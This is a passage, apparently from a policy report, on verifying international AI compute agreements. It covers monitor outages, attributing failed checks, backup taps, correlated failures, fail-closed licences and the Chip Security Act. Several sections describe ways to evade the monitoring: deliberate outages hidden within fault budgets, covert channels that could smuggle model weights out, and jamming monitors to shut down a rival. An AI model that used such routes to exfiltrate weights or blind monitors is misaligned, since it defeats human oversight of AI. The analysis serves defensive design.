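If each attack affects both instruments, and each instrument independently has a 95% chance of raising an alert, attacks will cause a double alert about once every five and a half years. About six in seven double alerts would then come from attacks.

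This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. Suppose a burst pipe, a power cut or a bad software update disables both instruments at a given site once in ten years. Across 1,000 sites there would be 100 such accidents a year, and only about one double alert in 550 would be an attack. Even if each site had such an accident once in a thousand years, the probability that a double alert was an attack would be 15%.

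The verifier should therefore check for a shared cause before treating a double alert as hostile. An electricity supplier can confirm a power cut, and a software supplier can say whether it released an update that night.

An adversary who understands this calculation will try to disturb only one instrument, so a verifier that ignored single alerts would be easy to evade. At two alerts a day, the verifier can look at every one, at least briefly, and reserve costly inspections for alerts supported by further evidence.

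### The attribution problem

Statistics can show which alerts deserve attention, but they cannot establish what happened in a particular case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. When a check fails, the mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that changed a bit in a chip's memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case.

If the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, deterrence weakens. A covert adversary that would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating is deterred only if the chance of exposure is at least 10%. Suppose the monitors detect half of all violations, but the operator explains away nine out of ten of those. The chance of exposure is then only 5%, which is too low to deter the adversary.

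If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, the 2,000 monitors would lead to two accusations a day, almost all of them false. Cankaya expects that an agreement run this way would quickly collapse. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

One of the two remedies he proposes is to test the system before relying on it, to learn which false positives are typical and where they come from. One source is random memory errors. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of these errors, one that found rates of up to about one per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. At the higher rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about two a month. Repeating the computation usually separates such an error from a false declaration, because only the false declaration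 fails again.

Cankaya's other remedy is for the prover and verifier to agree beforehand on a procedure for gradually increasing disclosure and investigation until they can attribute the mismatch to technical error or malice. How governments should deal with each other in the meantime is a separate problem. He leaves the content of the investigation open, since it is partly a political question, but he distinguishes between failed checks that need different treatment.

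The clearest case is when the prover cannot supply data matching a hash that the verifier challenges, which Cankaya's rules treat as an outright failure. This is strict, since an honest operator could lose data when a disk breaks, but operators can protect themselves by keeping extra copies. If the data match but re-running the job gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a technical problem, a false description of how the operator ran the job, or a different job. They also investigate if the prover's and verifier's own computers disagree about the result, and neither side receives any findings until they resolve the disagreement.

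The verifier can abuse faults too. If it made its equipment fail on purpose, each failure could reveal one bit of the prover's secret information. Cankaya therefore suggests a fault budget, an agreed rate of failures above which either side may become suspicious.

Even after a verifier establishes that somebody cheated, one or more of the cloud company, its customer and the government behind them could be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help identify the culprit. A cloud company should normally notice a customer's violation before a foreign verifier does. If it reports the violation promptly, suspicion falls on the customer, but if it says nothing, it may be complicit.

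### The objection from false positives

Commenters on Cankaya's draft doubted that an agreed procedure could solve the problem. Their main concern was his proposal to use AI models as inspectors, which would read samples of the prover's records and judge whether the work was allowed. One commenter argued that covert adversaries are deterred only if a flag means cheating. If the inspectors raised many false flags, a cheater would not need to avoid detection, because it could keep its violations within the normal level of error and the verifier would learn to ignore the flags. The commenter concluded that the detector's false-positive rate limits what any procedure can attribute to cheating, whoever runs it.

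Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If an AI inspector wrongly flagged one job in a thousand, every million jobs would produce 1,000 false flags. Ten real violations would be easy to miss among them. A second AI inspector could remove many of the false flags, but fewer if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

The objection applies much less to hashes, which almost never mismatch by accident if both sides have the same data. Re-running a job falls somewhere in between. Cankaya argues that operators can make inference exactly repeatable if they record a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the steps before it.

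It also overstates the role of the first detector. An investigation can collect evidence that the detector never had, such as camera footage, a repeated computation or an employee's account. A high false-positive rate makes investigations more numerous and expensive, but it does not determine how each one ends. The commenter's conclusion does hold when there is no further evidence to collect, which will be common for computing that no instrument recorded.

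A fault budget can expose some cheaters who hide deliberate outages among ordinary faults, but only if it is specific enough, for example by counting faults at each site. The 2,000 monitors produce about 60 faults in a 30-day month, and the total normally varies by seven or eight in either direction, so five deliberate outages would go unnoticed in it. A site with two monitors should have a fault only about once every 500 days. Across all 1,000 sites, chance alone would produce three faults at the same site in one month only about once in two and a half years, so five deliberate outages at one site would stand out. Counting faults would not catch an operator who spread the outages across many sites or needed only one 13-minute outage to copy a model.

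## Keeping some oversight running during a disruption

When a monitor fails, the verifier can find out what the chips do during the outage only if another instrument is already recording, because computing leaves nothing to measure afterwards. The parties therefore have to set up backups in advance, and a backup is useful only if it can survive whatever disabled the original.

### What the parties can prepare

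Monitors need their own power in case they lose their supply while generators keep the servers running. If the whole site loses power, the chips stop too, and there is little computing to miss. The battery should last until somebody can reach the device. The draft treaty's standard is 12 hours for inspectors to arrive from an international airport, so a day's reserve would be sensible once a flight is included. For a monitor that draws 100 watts, that is 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about what four car batteries hold.

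Monitors also need a link that does not run through the same trench as the operator's fibre. A small satellite transmitter would work. However, Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests jamming radio signals inside the building so that servers cannot secretly communicate by radio. If this is done, the transmitter would have to stand outside the jammed area, connected to the monitor by fibre. A host state could still jam the satellite signal.

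When every link is down, a monitor can store its records and send them later. If only the tap's link had failed at the site with 10,000 H100s, where the network tap sent nothing from 2 a.m. until noon, the tap could have stored ten hours of packet hashes. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces up to 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second when serving customers. In their worst case, each token leaves in its own packet and gets its own 32-byte hash. The hashes would then fill 23 terabytes, or about €400 of hard drives at the price they quote. With one hash per hundred packets, they would fill only 230 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

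Somebody could break into the tap during the outage and rewrite its stored log. A committed record limits this risk by sending the verifier a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the log while the tap is still writing it. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can change an old entry without changing every later one. The tap then only has to send its latest hash, say once a minute. Over ten hours that comes to 19 kilobytes, which even a very slow satellite link could carry. Without being detected, an intruder could falsify only the entries made since the last hash was sent.

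If no link survives, the verifier has to rely on a storage device. Cankaya notes that collecting records in batches requires a trusted storage medium, with both sides watching the retrieval. He prefers to stream hashes over a fibre that the prover can observe, which avoids both requirements. They apply again if the fibre is cut, so the parties should agree on a storage device and seal it in advance.

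The parties should also agree on spare monitors. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the prover scan the devices, take a random sample apart and oversee manufacturing. These checks would take far too long during an outage, but the parties could do them beforehand and lock the approved spares in a room at the site under both sides' seals. Storing spares on site also avoids a risky journey, since Cankaya warns that a dishonest verifier could slip an "impostor" tap in among the real ones before installation.

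A small stock of spare monitors is enough for ordinary faults. Suppose a site has two monitors, each of which fails once every 1,000 days on average, and a new spare takes 14 days to arrive. With one spare in stock, there is about a 3% chance that another monitor will fail before the new one arrives. With two spares, the chance of running out is about 0.04%. But spares can become outdated. In a discussion summarised by Blair and Rowe, nuclear specialists described obsolete hardware and software as a continuing problem, and data center networks change faster than uranium stores.

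Inspectors can do the work of some monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built. An inspector at the site can install a spare tap, count chips, or make sure that a cable stays unplugged, but she can't see what a chip is computing. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors at all times, and an AI agreement could copy this. Escorts would then need to be on duty at all hours, or the inspected country could use a missing escort as an excuse to refuse the inspector entry.

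Contact with employees needs no equipment. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, so they can recognise false ones, and offering anonymity and rewards to those who report violations. Regular in-person meetings matter most in an outage, because a verifier that already meets several employees every month can ask them what happened during it without having to find them first. The questions would have to stay within a narrow, agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

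### Which layers survive which disruption

The first table shows what each of the six layers needs to keep collecting evidence, assuming taps and sensors have batteries and local storage.

| Layer | Site power | External link | Operator's cooperation | Host state's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Yes | Only to report | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | No, while the battery lasts | Only to report | Yes | Yes |
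| Analog sensors | No, while the battery lasts | Only to report | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | No | No | Helpful | Helpful |
| Staff interviews | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | No | No | No | No |

The second table shows the likely effect of four disruptions on the same layers.

| Layer | Cable cut | Site loses power | Inspectors expelled | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
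| Security features in chips | Record, report later | Stop, as does computing | Run unchecked | Lost in damaged buildings |
| Network taps | Record, report later | Run on battery | Run unchecked | Lost in damaged buildings |
| Analog sensors | Record, report later | Run on battery | Run unchecked | Lost in damaged buildings |
| Whistleblower programs | Continue | Continue | Lose meetings in person | Continue with difficulty |
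| Staff interviews | Continue | Continue | Stop | Stop until travel is safe |
| National intelligence | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues, perhaps with other priorities |

A cable cut is the easiest disruption to prepare for, since a disk and a battery preserve most of the evidence. An expulsion of inspectors is much harder, because although the instruments may run for months, nobody can replace a failed part, and each week without inspections gives the verifier less reason to trust them. Four of the six layers also need the host state's permission, which engineering cannot replace.

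An armed attack may leave intelligence, satellite images and a few employees as the only sources of information. The damage to Amazon's buildings in the Gulf suggests that fire and water could disable monitoring instruments even if they have backup batteries. The remaining sources would be unlikely to show whether surviving chips had run a particular training job.

### Why three channels can fail like one

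A verifier with several channels can easily overestimate how often at least one will work by assuming that their outages are independent. If a site has three channels, each down 1% of the time, this assumption implies that all three are down at once only one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's outages have a cause that disables all three, such as a failed power supply. Each channel is then down 0.1% of the time for the shared reason and 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that all three are down becomes

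0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, which is nearly nine hours a year. In that time 100,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft treaty would allow for a whole new model. In 32 seconds they could perform only a thousandth as much.

Adding a fourth channel of the same kind would shorten those nine hours by 23 seconds. Halving the proportion of outages that are shared would cut more than four hours. Adding a channel that worked only half the time would cut just as much, provided it shared no weaknesses with the other three. Monthly meetings with employees may therefore add more protection than another excellent sensor on the same circuit.

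To find shared causes of failure, the verifier can list, for each pair of instruments, every event that would stop both. The two instruments may share a room, a software supplier, a clock, or a technician. Some remedies are cheap, such as updating instruments one at a time, several days apart, or receiving data in two countries instead of one.

Cost still limits how many channels a verifier can have. According to Blair and Rowe, nuclear inspectors weigh the cost of extra equipment against the cost of verifying the material again. The same comparison justifies spending more on backups at a data center, because nobody can repeat the measurement there.

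These probabilities describe accidents. Against a deliberate attack, it matters more how many separate acts it would take to disable every channel.

### Rules from nuclear plants and computer security

US law requires nuclear power plants to be able to keep monitoring alarms after an attack disables one of their alarm stations. The regulation, 10 CFR 73.55 (eCFR, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*), requires two alarm stations on site, each with an operator on duty at all times, and every intrusion alarm must appear in both. In the kind of attack the plant must be able to withstand, no single act may disable both stations. The operator in the surviving station must still be able to assess alarms, direct the response and call for outside help.

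The regulation also requires alarm devices and their cables to test themselves and reveal tampering, and the system to report automatically when a component fails or switches to backup power. Plants must be able to contact the local police by radio or microwave as well as by telephone. An operator in one station cannot switch off a detector without the agreement of the operator in the other, which makes it harder for one corrupt employee to disable the plant's detectors.

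When a safeguard fails, a nuclear plant has to use a substitute, which regulators call a compensatory measure. If a scanner at the gate breaks, guards have to search people and vehicles by hand. If somebody may have copied a key or learned a password, the plant must keep extra precautions in place until it fixes the problem. A related rule for stored spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, requires "timely compensatory measures" whenever staff discover a system is not working, so that overall security does not fall.

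Computer security has similar rules for audit logs, the records of who did what on a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one, control AU-5, in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Organisations following AU-5 alert named people within a set time when logging fails, and decide beforehand what else to do, from taking no further action to shutting the system down.

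Several optional additions to AU-5 would suit a network tap. One is a warning before log storage fills up. Another rejects or delays traffic beyond what the log can handle, so that nothing passes unrecorded. A third is an alternate logging system, which may offer only some of the main system's functions because it is a short-term solution. NIST also says logs are commonly sent to a separate system, with local storage holding them until a connection is available. Logs can also go onto write-once media, which would make a tap's stored hashes harder to alter.

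A verifier at a data center could adopt the single-act test, the self-checking cables and the automatic notice of battery power almost unchanged. The rule about switching off detectors would have to require one person from each side, so that neither the prover nor the verifier could disable a monitor alone. The parties could also agree on a compensatory measure for each instrument, such as unplugging a cable when its tap fails.

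Compute monitoring differs from nuclear plant security mainly in whom the rules are meant to stop. A nuclear plant's owner and its regulator both want to keep saboteurs out, so it makes sense to put both alarm stations inside the plant. A data center's owner may be the suspect and could disable both stations if they were on its site, so at least one has to be outside the host country. NIST lets organisations set their own deadlines and responses, but a prover and a verifier with opposing interests would have to negotiate each of these before the first outage.

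NIST also lists overwriting the oldest records as a possible response to a logging failure. This may be reasonable for a company protecting its own computers, but an operator under inspection could erase evidence by generating enough traffic to overwrite it. A tap should stop accepting traffic before it erases records the verifier has not received.

Compensatory measures at a data center can restrict what the operator can do, but they seldom replace the missing data. Guards can search bags by hand when a scanner breaks, but inspectors have no manual way to read network traffic or measure FLOP.

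### How a boundary tap works and what it costs

A second set of monitors is realistic only if it is affordable. The best cost estimates are for network taps. These estimates distinguish traffic between a data center and the outside world (north-south) from traffic among the chips and storage inside it (east-west).

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose hashes north-south traffic and also removes ways to send secret messages. It usually sits where the operator has just decrypted incoming traffic. Every packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields can hold almost any value, so an operator could hide a message in them. The device overwrites those fields. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could encode a message in their timing.

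The new header values have to be random, and whoever picked them could use them to send secret messages. The prover and the verifier therefore each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of what the other side's processors send out, so each can check the other's equipment instead of having to trust it.

If all of a site's traffic has to pass through a recording device, a breakdown cuts the site off. Customers lose their service, but nothing leaves unrecorded. A passive tap diverts some of the light in a fibre to a recorder, and if the recorder fails, the traffic continues without a record. Interrupting the traffic is safer at the site's boundary, where a model could be sent out within minutes.

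Cankaya estimates the cost of the taps from the amount of traffic they would handle. A unit of 256 chips serving a language model sends out less than one gigabit per second, so a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be cautious, he multiplies this by a hundred. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 200,000 chips, cost roughly $9.3 billion, so the taps would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a site that size.

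This figure covers only materials, not development, installation or the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps, which could easily cost more than the taps. The traffic estimate is also uncertain, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses the boundary of an AI data center. But even a complete second set of hardware would bring the total to only about 0.02%.

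The prover's records would cost more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would need up to 1,260 petabytes a year to store everything it sent out, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. This assumes no compression and very wasteful packaging, and they think better methods could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

East-west taps cost more but provide more information. Taps between chips and storage, at about 0.3% to 0.5% of a data center's cost, could show which models and datasets the chips load. Taps among the chips, at 0.2% to 1.5%, could sample the calculations chips exchange during training. However, manufacturers are connecting more chips within a single rack by copper cable, and optical splitters don't work on copper. Cankaya thinks a planned Nvidia rack with 576 processors could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026 without any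 of the traffic between its processors reaching an optical tap.

Supply is another obstacle. Installing taps among the chips at all the world's AI data centers would take about 390,000 optical switches, but manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya expects boundary taps to come first, storage taps within months or a year, and the rest over several years. Until then, most sites would have no inner layer of taps to rely on if a boundary tap failed.

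Information can leak past even a working boundary tap, because small, legitimate variations in a model's answers can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full load could smuggle out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. An open 10-gigabit connection would need only 13 minutes. The leak would shrink if operators made their models' answers exactly repeatable.

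### Do more monitors create more problems than they solve?

Operators have good reason to resist extra monitors. Each one is another device that can break, and any installed for a foreign government could be a spying tool.

Adding a second tap on the same traffic reduces gaps in monitoring, because a gap then occurs only when both taps are down. A single tap that is down 1% of the time leaves gaps totaling 88 hours a year. With two such taps, the total falls to about nine and a half hours if a tenth of each tap's outages also affect the other. The second tap also roughly doubles the number of repairs and gives the verifier more alerts to handle.

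An operator will care more about interruptions to its business. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips serving customers at full capacity earn about $100,000 a day. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would lose more than $3 million in an hour if its taps failed and blocked all traffic. That is several times the price of a spare set, so the operator has its own reason to want backups, as long as they can take over the traffic when the main taps fail. Two taps in a row on the same fibre would make interruptions more likely, because a failure in either could block the traffic.

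The risk of leaks depends more on what the devices send out than on how many there are. Two taps that hash the same packets in the same way give the verifier no extra information. A backup link that carries only one summary hash a minute reveals less than the main link does. Devices from a second supplier would be independent of the first supplier's mistakes, but the prover would have to check another factory and another design.

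Hashes can reveal secrets if they cover too little text. A model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash every possibility and read the operator's output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover ordinary text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per response packet, or one hash for every hundred packets. Backup taps need the same setting, because a spare hurriedly configured to hash every packet could expose text that the main tap protected.

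An operator could also use real or faked equipment failures to send signals through the tap. A site with 200,000 chips should have about 96 hardware failures a day, and the operator could send roughly a thousand bits a day by choosing when each one interrupts a response. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take millions of years, but a short message could get through.

The objection is stronger against the stored records than against the taps. To answer a later challenge, the operator may have to keep every response it sends to customers, including those it would otherwise delete. That archive would attract thieves, and privacy law may forbid keeping parts of it. A second copy protects against disk failure but gives thieves another target. The parties need to agree on how long the operator must keep the records, who may open them, and how to handle material that the law requires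 the operator to delete.

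## Whether computing should stop when monitoring stops

Backup monitors make outages shorter and rarer, but some outages will still leave the verifier without the data it needs. The parties have to decide what the chips may do during those outages. A fail-closed rule requires computing to stop when monitoring stops, while a fail-open rule allows it to continue.

Engineers make the same choice for ordinary machines, based on which failure would do more harm. A train's air brakes fail closed. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes engage. An electrically locked fire exit usually fails open, because a door that stayed locked in a power cut could trap people. The choice is harder for a data center, because both stopping and continuing can do serious harm.

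The rule also affects who would want to break the monitors. If computing continues during an outage, a cheating operator benefits. If computing stops, the operator loses money, but a rival that wants the site shut down benefits.

### The argument for stopping

The argument for a fail-closed rule is that a monitoring gap can hide a serious violation, and some violations cannot be undone. If the verifier stops the chips unnecessarily, the operator can switch them on again. The verifier should therefore stop the chips if it cannot rule out a violation.

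Whether a gap in monitoring can hide a serious violation depends on the size of the site and on which instruments are still working. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about three days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but one with 1,000 needs more than nine months. Shutting down the smaller site after an hour would make little sense, unless the worry was that somebody might copy a model, which takes minutes at a site of any size.

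The claim that a violation may be irreversible is well founded for the model a violation could produce, but not for the gap in monitoring. Barnett rates the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. He classes subversion of hardware monitoring as reversible, and development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If an agreement sets its training limit cautiously low, most runs that exceed it will not produce such a model.

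The claim that stopping is reversible is the weakest, because it is roughly true of a training run, which the operator can save and resume later, but not of services that other people depend on. The same chips might be checking payments for a bank, analysing radar data for an army or reading scans for a hospital, where restarting them later would not help a patient who needed a result during the stoppage.

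The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that disabling chips could endanger lives if the systems that use them lack proper shutdown or failover arrangements. A hospital that can switch to another data center may hardly notice a shutdown. But if one software fault stopped monitoring at both data centers, a fail-closed rule, which halts computing when monitoring stops, would shut down the backup too.

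Armed forces are a harder case, because losing computing for a few hours during a crisis could decide the outcome. A government would probably refuse to let its air defences depend on a working network tap, and might keep its military chips outside the agreement. Barnett expects some states to resist tracking of chips at sensitive military sites. A strict shutdown rule could therefore leave more computing unmonitored.

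Even if every claim held, the verifier would still have to weigh the two risks. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *H* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that the gap hides a violation which stopping would prevent, *H* is the harm from that violation, and *S* is the cost of stopping. On Cankaya's estimate of what chips earn by serving customers, a site with 100,000 of them makes about $39 million a day. A ten-hour stop would cost about $16 million.

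Suppose that one alert in 3,800 comes from an attack, as in the earlier example of 2,000 monitors, and that only attacks hide violations. Stopping at every alert would then be worthwhile if a hidden violation did more than about $62 billion of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible from a model that could help cause a pandemic, but not from most breaches of a training limit. If camera footage raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 44, the threshold would fall to about $700 million. An operator might also exploit an innocent fault, which would lower both thresholds. The money lost is a poor measure of *S* when stopping would affect patients, but the right response still depends on the evidence about each outage.

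### How a chip could be made to stop

A regulator can order an operator to switch off its chips, but a cheating operator may ignore the order. Several proposals would therefore build the restriction into the hardware.

One option is a licence that the chip's owner has to keep renewing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a January 2024 proposal of this kind from RAND, in which each licence would let a chip do a limited amount of processing. The chip would check the licence's digital signature, work until it reached the limit, and then stop until it received a new licence. The licence is called "offline" because the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator.

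*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that it may be possible to add periodic authorisation to existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Secure boot would keep out unapproved firmware, and rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse older versions, would prevent the owner from reinstalling one without the authorisation check. A determined owner could still attack the chip physically.

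Petrie and Aarne suggest that the regulator could renew the chips' licence only if auditors had received evidence that the chips had followed the rules. This would make the licence fail-closed. If monitoring failed, the auditors would have no evidence, the regulator would not renew the licence, and the chips would stop without a shutdown order.

The length of the licence then only loosely determines how long computing can continue. If each licence lasts 30 days and a monitor fails on a random day, the chips may have anywhere from a few minutes to nearly a month left. A month is also far too long for a site with 100,000 H100s. If the regulator instead issued a new three-day licence every day, the chips would always have between two and three days left.

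A licence could also set a limit in FLOP. An allowance of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip would hold a site with 100,000 chips to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP however fast they ran. But the count would include work for customers, so a compliant site running at 40% of peak speed would use up its allowance in about 35 hours.

Petrie and Aarne go further in their own proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A "Guarantee Processor" would monitor what an AI chip does and check it against agreed rules. A "Secure Enclosure" around the hardware would protect it from physical tampering.

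Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure enough to verify past use. A binding promise about future use needs a tamper-responding enclosure, which would permanently disable the chip before an intruder could extract its secret keys or bypass the rules. Otherwise, an owner that no longer cared about being caught could remove the Guarantee Processor and use the chip freely.

The Guarantee Processor could block computing and later allow it again, but the enclosure would disable the chip permanently. A broken network connection should not trigger the enclosure's response, which is meant for physical intrusion.

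False alarms would be expensive. At about $31,000 for an H100, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about $3 million of hardware a year if each enclosure triggered wrongly once in a thousand years. That might be tolerable, but an earthquake or a design fault that triggered all of them at once would destroy about $3 billion of hardware. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-positive rate among their design goals, but they had not built an enclosure on which to measure it.

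Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention chips with secure boot and rollback protection, and a prototype that measures power from outside the chip. In April 2025, they still listed the enclosure and a trustworthy Guarantee Processor as future projects. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started today, that displacement would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

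### Blinding the monitors to shut down a rival

The main objection to a fail-closed rule is that anyone who can stop the monitoring can shut down a rival's data center. Iranian drones had to hit Amazon's buildings to interrupt its services in the Gulf. Under a fail-closed rule, an attacker might cause the same interruption without damaging any servers, by cutting the monitors' cables and jamming their backup radio link.

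Such an attack would cost far less than the damage it caused. Stopping a site with 100,000 chips would cost its owner $39 million a day, so stopping ten such sites would cost $390 million a day. If all ten depended on one licence server, the attacker would need to attack only that server. The attacker could also hope to pass the attack off as a fault.

A hostile verifier, such as a rival government, could stop the target's AI systems without an attack by withholding a licence renewal and saying that the monitoring data never arrived. It could wait until a military crisis, when the interruption would do the most damage. The target might reasonably interpret the loss of its AI systems as the start of an attack and respond accordingly, even if the real cause was a broken power supply.

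This objection is decisive against stopping every chip automatically as soon as a monitor fails, but weaker against slower or narrower rules. Under a fail-open rule, which lets chips keep running when monitoring fails, an operator could train whatever it liked for as long as it kept the monitors broken, unless the rule set a time limit.

Multi-party approval would make a shutdown harder to abuse. Petrie and Aarne propose that flexHEG accept a change to its rules only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it. An agreement could require the same for a shutdown. If five governments each held a key and any three together could stop a site, a rival with one key could not stop it alone.

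But the effect depends on what happens when no message arrives. If three of the five governments had to approve every licence renewal, an attacker who cut the site's only link would block approvals from all five, and the chips would stop although nobody had voted to stop them. If three had to approve a stop, the chips would keep running when the link failed, and a cheating operator could cut the link to avoid receiving the order.

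A grace period limits both problems by letting the chips run for a fixed time after monitoring stops. An attacker would have to block the monitors for that whole time, while engineers repaired them and investigators looked for the culprit, so ten minutes of jamming would achieve nothing. But a state could probably keep up an attack for days, and the grace period has to end before the site could complete a prohibited run. Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours, so its grace period would have to be short.

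The parties can also separate evidence from enforcement by using monitors that record and report but cannot switch anything off. People would decide how to respond to a gap in monitoring. Someone who hacked a monitor could then cut off the verifier's data but could not shut down the site. The response would be slower than an automatic shutdown, and an operator could defy the decision, leaving other governments to consider sanctions or force.

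Separation seems the better starting point for an agreement between rival states. Few governments would give a rival's equipment power over their hospitals and armed forces, and tamper-evident hardware is closer to ready than hardware that disables itself. Automatic action is easier to justify where people would respond too slowly, for example when an outgoing connection must be closed before somebody copies a model.

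### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The same dispute has come up in American politics over export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Some proposals would have chips report their location or include a "kill switch" for disabling them remotely.

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company responded in a post, in English and Chinese, that its chips contained no kill switches, backdoors or spyware. The company also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling features in hardware, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

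Nvidia's argument is mainly about controls built permanently into a chip. As PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises it, a user can turn off phone-finding software and its maker can fix a flaw with an update, but neither is possible with these controls.

Nvidia's example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers who found a similar flaw in an AI chip's controls could disable American chips everywhere, including those in critical infrastructure.

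This is a strong argument against a secret or permanent kill switch under one party's control. It applies less to flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be open source, so that outsiders can check it for backdoors, and updatable if several parties agree. But any mechanism that can stop a chip is still a target for attackers, even if many people have inspected it.

The argument applies even less to location checks, which do not stop anything. Critics of the chip industry also doubt its claims about feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a bill on the subject, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to a request for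 comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia has since moved towards its own tracking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Three days later its chief executive promoted the software to a Senate committee as a way to detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The requirement fits Nvidia's objection to permanent hardware controls, because Nvidia can still update software, but it fits less well with the argument that users should be able to turn such features off.

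### What the Chip Security Act would require

Foster's bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text on June 28 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

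On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. This was the last approval the bills needed to be included, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act is not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the June text.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, or a signal between the chip and a trusted server that indicates the chip's location.

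The Act would be fail-open, since nothing in its text makes a chip stop if a check fails. The department may require companies to report the failure, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The Act also states that it does not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would prevent a chip from working outside permitted places). But the Act would not ban kill switches, and it would leave the department's other enforcement powers intact.

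The reporting requirement has weakened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March text, under which the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. Under the June version, it only "may include" one. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also points out that the original bill allowed 180 days for the first security mechanisms, not a year. She objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

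The Act would do little to monitor computing itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law observes that knowing a chip is in Singapore would not show whether it belongs to an American cloud company or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, so a rival government could not use it to check American training. The Act might help an AI agreement most by creating an optional register of exported chips and their users, which Rehman wants Congress to make compulsory.

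### Steps between running and stopping

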